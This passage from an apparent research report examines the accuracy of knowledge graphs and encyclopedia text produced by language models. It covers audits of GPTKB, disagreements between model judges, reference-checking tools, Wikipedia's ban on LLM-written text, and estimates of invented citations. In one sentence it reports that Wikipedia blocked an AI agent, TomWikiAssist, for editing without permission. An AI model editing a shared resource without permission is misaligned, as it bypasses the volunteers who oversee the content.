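The share of true triples rose from 31% to 75.5% to 94.5% across the three versions. But the share of false triples also rose between the first two versions, from 7% to 19.5%, which would be strange if the only change were a better model. Most of the first version's triples were rated "plausible", and hardly any of v1.5's were. If "plausible" counts as true, accuracy according to the model judges falls from 92% to 80.5%, then rises to 98.3%.

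Llama 3.1 70B judged the triples in the first version. A program searched for each triple's subject and object, and Llama decided whether the first five snippets supported, or "entailed," the triple. A triple could be "plausible" because it was true but obscure or too vague to check. GPT-4o mini tended to give wordy objects, such as "various fish species" for the wildlife of the river Elbe.

The model made a large difference. In 2024, Hu and colleagues also built small graphs of about 20,000 entities with other models and judged them all the same way. Web results supported 38% of the triples from GPT-4o mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o. Much of the increase from 31% to 75.5% could therefore be real.

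The rise from v1.5 to 2.0 is harder to attribute to the model, because the labelling changed a lot. The judge for 2.0 wrote its own search queries and was given a one-sentence description of the subject. When Hu and colleagues removed the descriptions, the share of triples rated true fell from 92.8% to 80.0%, and the share rated false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. They also tried Llama 4 Scout as a judge, with fixed queries and only the triple as input. This setup, which is close to how they had judged v1.5, rated 79.9% of the triples true and 19.9% false. By that measure, the share of true triples is about four percentage points higher in 2.0 than in v1.5, and the share of false ones is no lower.

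That comparison is probably too harsh on 2.0. The descriptions are part of the graph, and a fact about "Victoria Street railway station" is more useful if readers know which station it means. The graph's builders also included the description when prompting GPT-5.1 for facts, to identify the entity. But GPT-5.1 wrote both the descriptions and the facts, so a judge that relies on the description may accept a mistake that appears in both. People were also stricter without descriptions, rating 83.5% of GPT-5.1's triples true in a preliminary test, compared with 94.5% in the final audit.

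In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined 50 triples from version 1.5 of the graph that they could not verify. In 32 of them (64%), the object was wrong but usually related to the right one. For instance, the graph lists William McKinley, who died in 1901, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. McKinley did represent Ohio in Congress, but for a different district.

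Another nine triples had ambiguous, obscure or nonexistent subjects. Nine more had relations that made no sense, probably because the program had merged different relations. In one, the "method" of the television series *Connections* is tt0078588, its number in a film database. Better matching of entities and relations, as in 2.0, could fix some of these 18 triples. About a quarter of v1.5's triples weren't rated true, so fixing every problem of these two kinds would raise its accuracy by at most about nine percentage points.

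Precision also depends on how many facts a model generates. In the preliminary test for 2.0, the small model GPT-5 nano had a precision of 86.5%, slightly above GPT-5.1's 83.5%. But it generated a median of eight triples per entity, compared with 47 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 therefore generated more than five times as many true facts, along with many more false ones.

GPT-5.1's facts are very probably more accurate than GPT-4o mini's, but the series doesn't show by how much. One judge could measure the difference by checking samples from all three graphs in the same way.

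### Agreement between human and model judges

Human and model judges found almost the same share of true triples in both v1.5 and 2.0. The model labeled a larger share of triples false than people did in v1.5 (19.5% versus 14%) but a smaller share in 2.0 (0.5% versus 2%). Neither difference is firm evidence of bias, since people found only 14 false triples in v1.5, and in 2.0 people found four and the model found five.

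The choice of model judge can matter much more. Without descriptions, Llama 4 Scout, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated 76% to 84% of GPTKB 2.0's triples as true. But Llama rated 19.9% false and none plausible, while Opus rated 1.7% false and 19.2% plausible, and Gemini's ratings were similar to Opus's. Hu and colleagues attribute this to search, because Opus and Gemini could write their own search queries and Llama could not. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of search. Either way, a published error rate of 2% or 20% may depend mainly on whether the judge treats missing evidence as a contradiction.

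Similar totals can also hide disagreements about single facts. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory and GPT-4.1 nano check the claims. To test this judge, they had a person correct its verdicts on 99 claims it had checked against Wikipedia, 33 for each of its three verdicts. After correction, 37 claims were supported, 24 were refuted and 38 had too little evidence, so the judge was wrong about at least nine of the 33 claims it had called refuted. The person agreed with its other two verdicts more often, about 90% of the time.

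Precision also depends on how unverifiable claims are counted, especially when there are many of them. For subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge rated 68.4% of GPT-5 mini's claims as supported, 1.2% as contradicted and 30.5% as having too little evidence to decide. Leaving out the last group would give a precision of about 98%. Lin and colleagues handle this well by reporting both extremes. For Claude Sonnet 5, 53% of the extracted facts that they could check were correct. The figure would be 46% if all the uncheckable facts were wrong and 59% if they were all right.

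### Entities missing from Wikidata

Overall accuracy covers both new facts and facts already in public databases. For a pipeline that adds to Wikidata, the most relevant result covers entities that Wikidata lacks. In GPTKB 2.0, these made up 36.8% of the sample, and web searches confirmed that 90.5% of them existed. Another 4.9% were plausible, and 4.6% had no supporting evidence. In a separate sample of 200 from the whole graph, 96% were verifiable.

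The gap of 5.5 percentage points understates the difference between new and known entities, because the 96% includes both. If 96% of all entities and 90.5% of the new ones are verifiable, then about 99% of those already in Wikidata must be verifiable. The new entities are about ten times as likely to be unverifiable or only plausible. With 96% of entities real and 63.2% already in Wikidata, the coverage formula predicts that 89% of the new ones are real, which is close to 90.5%.

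Scaled up to the whole graph, these figures suggest that GPTKB 2.0 has about 530,000 verifiable entities that Wikidata lacks and about 56,000 unconfirmed ones. Not all of the unconfirmed entities are made up. The annotator rated as plausible a John Martin who supposedly represented South Carolina in the Continental Congress, but found no evidence for "God and Fatherland", supposedly the official English motto of the Colombian Air Force.

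Assuming that every entity with a Wikidata entry was verifiable allows a rough comparison with the earlier versions. In the first version, 37% of entities were in Wikidata and 74% were verifiable, so web searches would have confirmed about 59% of the entities missing from Wikidata. In v1.5, 43% were in Wikidata and 85.3% were verifiable, so the share confirmed would be about 74%. In 2.0, it was 90.5%. The increase may partly reflect a change in method, because people judged the new entities in 2.0 with the help of descriptions, while a model judged those in the earlier versions from names alone.

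An entity can exist while the graph's facts about it are wrong, and the audit of 2.0 doesn't give the accuracy of triples about new entities. v1.5 provides some indirect evidence. Ghosh and colleagues checked 100 triples from each layer of that graph, where a layer is the set of entities the same number of steps from the starting point. Deeper layers had fewer entities in Wikidata, but the accuracy of the triples stayed at around 75%. With 100 triples per layer, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the check could have missed a moderate decline.

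The encyclopedia articles suggest a decline. The judge found support for 57.6% of the claims about subjects that Wikipedia lacks, compared with 68.4% for those it covers. Part of the difference may come from the evidence. For covered subjects, the judge read the Wikipedia article. For the others, it read up to three pages from a list of 133 trusted sites, and those pages may have contained less about the subject. Saeed and Razniewski also left out subjects for which they found no usable pages, and a model is probably least reliable on those.

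## Observations from databases in public use

Whether GPTKB 2.0's accuracy of 94.5% is good enough depends on who maintains the database. As mentioned earlier, YAGO achieved 95%, and Knowledge Vault's failure to reach 99% was a reported reason for Google's decision, but neither figure is a formal entry requirement. Veseli and colleagues take the reported reason from a 2021 account by Weikum and colleagues.

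To make the gap between these percentages easier to judge, the last column converts each one to a count of wrong entries among the 27.2 million statements that GPT-3 could have added to Wikidata.

| Accuracy | Wrong entries per million | Wrong entries in 27.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 2.7 million |
| 95% | 50,000 | 1.4 million |
| 99% | 10,000 | 270,000 |

At the estimated accuracy of 90%, each of Wikidata's roughly 24,000 volunteers would have had to find and correct about 113 errors. Without confidence thresholds, average precision in the 2023 tests was only 53% for GPT-3 and 49% for GPT-4.

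### Checking a fact against its own reference

*ProVe*, a paper about a program of the same name, describes Wikidata's standard as support from a source, not truth. More than 70% of Wikidata's triples have a reference, and editors don't have time to check over a billion of them by hand. The program estimates whether the web page an editor gave as a triple's reference supports the triple.

1. **Extract the text.** The program removes menus and code from the page and splits the rest into sentences. It keeps each sentence and each pair of neighbouring sentences as a passage, since a sentence about "he" may make sense only with the one before it.
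2. **Turn the triple into a sentence.** A small language model, T5, does this. Wikidata's relation "inception" covers founding, writing and painting, so (*Olympia*, inception, 1863) should become "*Olympia* was painted in 1863".
3. **Select passages.** A BERT model scores each passage from −1 to 1 for relevance. Where passages overlap, the program keeps the more relevant one, and the five with the highest scores become the evidence.
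4. **Judge.** A second BERT model gives each passage three probabilities: that it supports the sentence, refutes it, or doesn't contain enough information. The program then combines the five results.

The paper proposes three ways to combine the passages' scores. One adds up the probabilities, weighted by relevance. Another accepts the reference if any passage is more likely to support the triple than not to, even if four others refute it. The third is a trained classifier that uses all the scores. In all three, the model processes each passage separately, because Wikidata's editors aren't supposed to draw their own conclusions from several passages.

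The researchers tested ProVe on real Wikidata triples and references that crowd workers had judged, with no artificial errors. It judged 79.4% of the references correctly, and 87.5% of those that state the fact in ordinary prose. The F1 score averaged over the two answers ("supports" and "doesn't support") was 57.4% on the full set and 82.9% on the prose pages. If the accuracy and F1 figures come from the same verdicts, F1 on the full set was about 88% for one answer and 27% for the other. Many pages give their facts in tables, charts or images, which are hard to turn into passages.

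This test covers only finding existing references that don't support their triples. The researchers leave two other uses to later work: checking whether a reference also supports neighbouring triples, and suggesting references for new triples. A pipeline that adds facts from a language model would need the second, because its candidate facts usually come without a source.

A triple can be false even when its cited source supports it. If a web page gives the wrong date of birth and an editor copies it into Wikidata, ProVe should find that the page supports the triple. A true triple can also lack support, for instance because a museum has reorganised its website and the old link now leads to the home page. ProVe's accuracy therefore can't be compared with that of verifiers that search for evidence and judge whether a triple is true, or used to estimate the share of accepted facts that are true.

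### Updates written by language models

*WINELL* (Reddy, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for news about the subject of a Wikipedia article and drafts changes for editors to approve. GPT-4.1 first reads the article and lists what kind of information belongs in each section. GPT-4.1 mini then searches the news, extracts facts and decides whether to ignore each one, add it or use it to replace older information. Finally, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on past human edits rewrites the paragraph.

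That training made the small model more selective. In a separate test, it included 91.7% of the key facts in a source and 18.7% of the commentary. GPT-4o included about as many of the facts (91.3%) but 53.1% of the commentary.

Five experienced Wikipedia editors, each with more than 1,000 edits, judged 100 of the system's suggestions. They accepted 68% unchanged (Wilson interval 58% to 76%), accepted 29% with revisions, and rejected 3% (1% to 8%). The most common problem was style or clarity, in 17% of cases, followed by subjective content and trivial changes, at 6.5% each.

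The combined 97% is not a measure of precision, because an editor can accept a suggestion for being relevant and well written, or fix a factual error while revising it. The suggestions were also about recent news and came with a source, which made them easier to check than a claim about an obscure person that a model has produced from memory.

The researchers also compared the system's suggestions with more than 1,400 factual edits that people made to 45 popular articles in 2024. The suggestions contained 34.4% of the facts in those edits, or 15.4% if a fact had to be in the same section. (The paper's text gives 33.2% instead of 34.4%, but its table lists 33.2% for a different measure.) When the researchers gave the system the sources that people had cited, the share rose to 62.2%, so the system had missed many of the facts because it hadn't found the right source.

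This comparison measures recall against the facts people happened to add, so facts that only the system found don't affect the score, whether they are true or false. The researchers expect the system to be at least as useful for neglected articles, but the test included only articles with at least 25 human edits in the year. The system also can't update infoboxes, the tables of facts from which DBpedia takes much of its data.

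### Rules on model-generated contributions

English Wikipedia's current rules would not allow such a system to edit on its own. In early March 2026, Wikipedia announced that editors may not use text from large language models to create or edit articles, because such text often breaks its core policies (InternetUA, *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті*, 2026). Editors may still use a model to improve their own writing, as long as they don't insert generated passages, and to help with translation. The ban was still in force in October (IBTimes UK, *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, 2026).

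A WINELL suggestion would probably break this rule even if a human approved it, because the wording would still come from a model. An editor could instead use the suggestion to find the news article and then write the sentence themselves. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's cofounder, proposed a similar division of work in June 2026. According to AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, he called the hallucination problem smaller than before but still "very, very bad". He said Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly, but that agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

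In an August interview (Thoma 2026, *Jimmy Wales*), Wales said the error rate was still too high for a model to be the final author, and that it rises as topics become more obscure. This matters for knowledge graphs because the entities missing from them are mostly obscure.

Volunteers, not Wales, set Wikipedia's rules, and they have been more sceptical of AI than he is. 404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI* describes an earlier dispute over his use of ChatGPT in reviewing an article. He thought it could be helpful, but editors replied that its output was full of mistakes. Wikipedia also blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist that had edited without permission.

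Wikidata has its own community and policies, so a ban on generated text in Wikipedia articles doesn't determine whether someone may add a generated triple to Wikidata. In 2023, Veseli and colleagues described Wikidata as "generally discouraging statistical inferences". Guessing a person's native language from their name, as GPT-3 often seems to have done, is a statistical inference. If an editor finds a reliable page that states the language and cites it, the statement no longer depends on the guess.

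Enforcing a ban is hard because people and models can write similar sentences. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, reports on WikiProject AI Cleanup, whose volunteers have been removing bad AI text from Wikipedia since 2023. Even a very high score from an AI detector isn't valid grounds for deleting a page through Wikipedia's fast procedure, so much of the volunteers' work is comparing the text with its cited sources.

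Some references in AI-written text are real but irrelevant. A passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French works that were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. Other references are to works that do not exist. Wales told Thoma about a new editor on German Wikipedia whose book references seemed to have typing errors in their ISBNs. The books did not exist. The editor had used an AI tool to produce the references and had not known that it could invent them.

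### Counting invented references

Scientific papers provide the best measurements of this problem, because software can look up whether a cited work exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint collections arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, a library of journal articles. They estimated that these collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

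The program looked for each title in two large indexes of academic work and found 95.1% of them. It then used GPT-4o mini to remove references to non-academic sources and correct badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, it searched Google Scholar for the rest.

An unmatched reference is ambiguous in the same way as an unmatched candidate for a knowledge graph. It may be invented, or it may be a real work that the indexes lack or the search missed. The researchers didn't try to decide this for each reference. The unmatched share had been roughly stable before late 2022, so they treated that level as the normal rate of gaps and matching errors, and counted only the increase above it as invented references. This method neatly avoids the need to know how complete the indexes are, but it gives only a total and can't identify the invented references.

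The increase was steepest from mid-2024. By August 2025, invented references made up an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The data end in that month, so the total for 2025 assumes that the trend continued to December. The PubMed Central part of that total is also scaled up from a 10% sample.

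*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that a *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues checked about 97.1 million references that had a standard identifier and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate far more, about 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Different methods probably explain much of the gap. Topaz and colleagues counted individual references that they could show to be fabricated, while the larger estimate is statistical and includes references without an identifier.

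Existing checks stop only a minority of invented references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times as high a rate of invented references as those they accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of invented references still got through. Journals published some bioRxiv preprints with 85.3% of their invented references still in place. Most affected papers contain only a few, so moderators can't solve the problem by removing a small number of very bad papers.

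Zhao and colleagues consider references to non-existent titles the easiest faulty references to detect. References to real works that don't support the claim, like those in the beetle article, are probably more common, and checking titles against an index can't reveal them. A program like ProVe addresses these, but it has to read the source.

### Errors that confirm themselves

A false triple in the graph will pass later lookups, and it can also spread to the outside sources that verifiers search. A website may copy it from the graph, and a web search will then find the website. A company may train a new model on the graph or the website, and that model may generate the triple again or accept it when used to check it.

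Even a few copied errors can lower a verifier's precision. In the earlier example of 18 new facts and 10 errors, precision was 89%. Suppose a web page has copied one of the ten errors, and the verifier always accepts that error because it finds the page. It then accepts an average of 2.8 errors instead of 2, and precision falls to 85%.

Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in a knowledge graph. The closest measured case again involves references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but appear as references in other papers. The share of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. A person or program that checks a reference by searching Google Scholar may find such an entry and conclude that the work exists.

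Their own method can also make this error. Its last step accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it. If a model gives several authors the same invented title and they cite it, the title can look real, which would make the total of 146,932 too low.

Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* that language models have affected articles in certain categories by about 1%. This figure measures the models' influence on the articles, not the rate of false statements. Huang and colleagues also warn that systems that retrieve text to answer questions may become less effective if models have contaminated that text.

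A page older than the triple's first appearance in the graph can't have copied it from there, so a pipeline should record when it accepted each fact and when the fact's source appeared. It can also exclude websites known to copy the graph. These precautions don't help if an older model made the same mistake and someone published it.

### Reviewing everything or only the doubtful cases

People can avoid this circularity by checking a source that doesn't depend on the graph, but their time is limited. Wikipedia's cleanup volunteers look first for suspicious wording or formatting, then check the references. According to 林, the volunteers' guide also suggests looking at the same editor's other recent additions, since someone who has added one invented reference may have added more. One volunteer has built a tool to flag references that don't seem to support the text, but it makes mistakes too.

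Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues take a similar approach to contradictions in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. Their system, CLAIRE, searches Wikipedia for claims that may conflict with other passages and shows them to a person with the evidence. The best fully automatic system in their tests had an area under the curve of 75.1%, which means that, given one inconsistent claim and one consistent claim, it would rate the inconsistent one as more suspicious about three times out of four. That is useful for deciding what to read first, but many inconsistent claims would still rank below consistent ones.

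No published study seems to have compared full review with selective review on the same knowledge graph, but the results of earlier experiments allow a rough calculation. Let E be the number of errors among the candidates, s the share of them that reviewers get to see, and r the share of those that they catch. The number of errors left is

E(1 − sr).

With full review, s is 1. The table assumes a million candidates, of which 90% are true. It also assumes that reviewers spend 70 seconds on each candidate, as in the earlier estimate for GPTKB 2.0, and that they catch 90% of the errors they see and never reject a true candidate. In the three rows with flags, reviewers see only the candidates a model would have rejected, at the rates given in earlier sections.

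| What people review | Candidates | Hours | Errors left | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 90.0% |
| A random fifth | 200,000 | 3,900 | 82,000 | 91.6% |
| Flags from a model judging its own database answers | 186,000 | 3,600 | 64,000 | 93.4% |
| Flags from Gemma 2 with search, rates for real errors (DBpedia) | 343,000 | 6,700 | 42,000 | 95.5% |
| Flags from Gemma 2 with search, rates for artificial errors (FactBench) | 150,000 | 2,900 | 22,000 | 97.6% |
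| Everything | 1,000,000 | 19,400 | 10,000 | 98.9% |

At the DBpedia rates, selective review takes about a third as long as full review but leaves four times as many errors. Of the 42,000 errors that remain, Gemma 2 accepted 36,000, so reviewers never saw them. Reviewing the flagged candidates takes about seven minutes per error caught, and reviewing the other 657,000 would take about 24. A project that needs 95% accuracy could reasonably review only the flagged candidates. Even full review would fall slightly short of 99%.

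The calculation probably overestimates the benefit of full review, because people who read hundreds of thousands of mostly correct facts are likely to become careless, as may have happened with the image labels on Wikimedia Commons. If hurried reviewers caught only 60% of the errors, full review would leave 40,000 of them, about as many as a careful review of the flagged third would leave.
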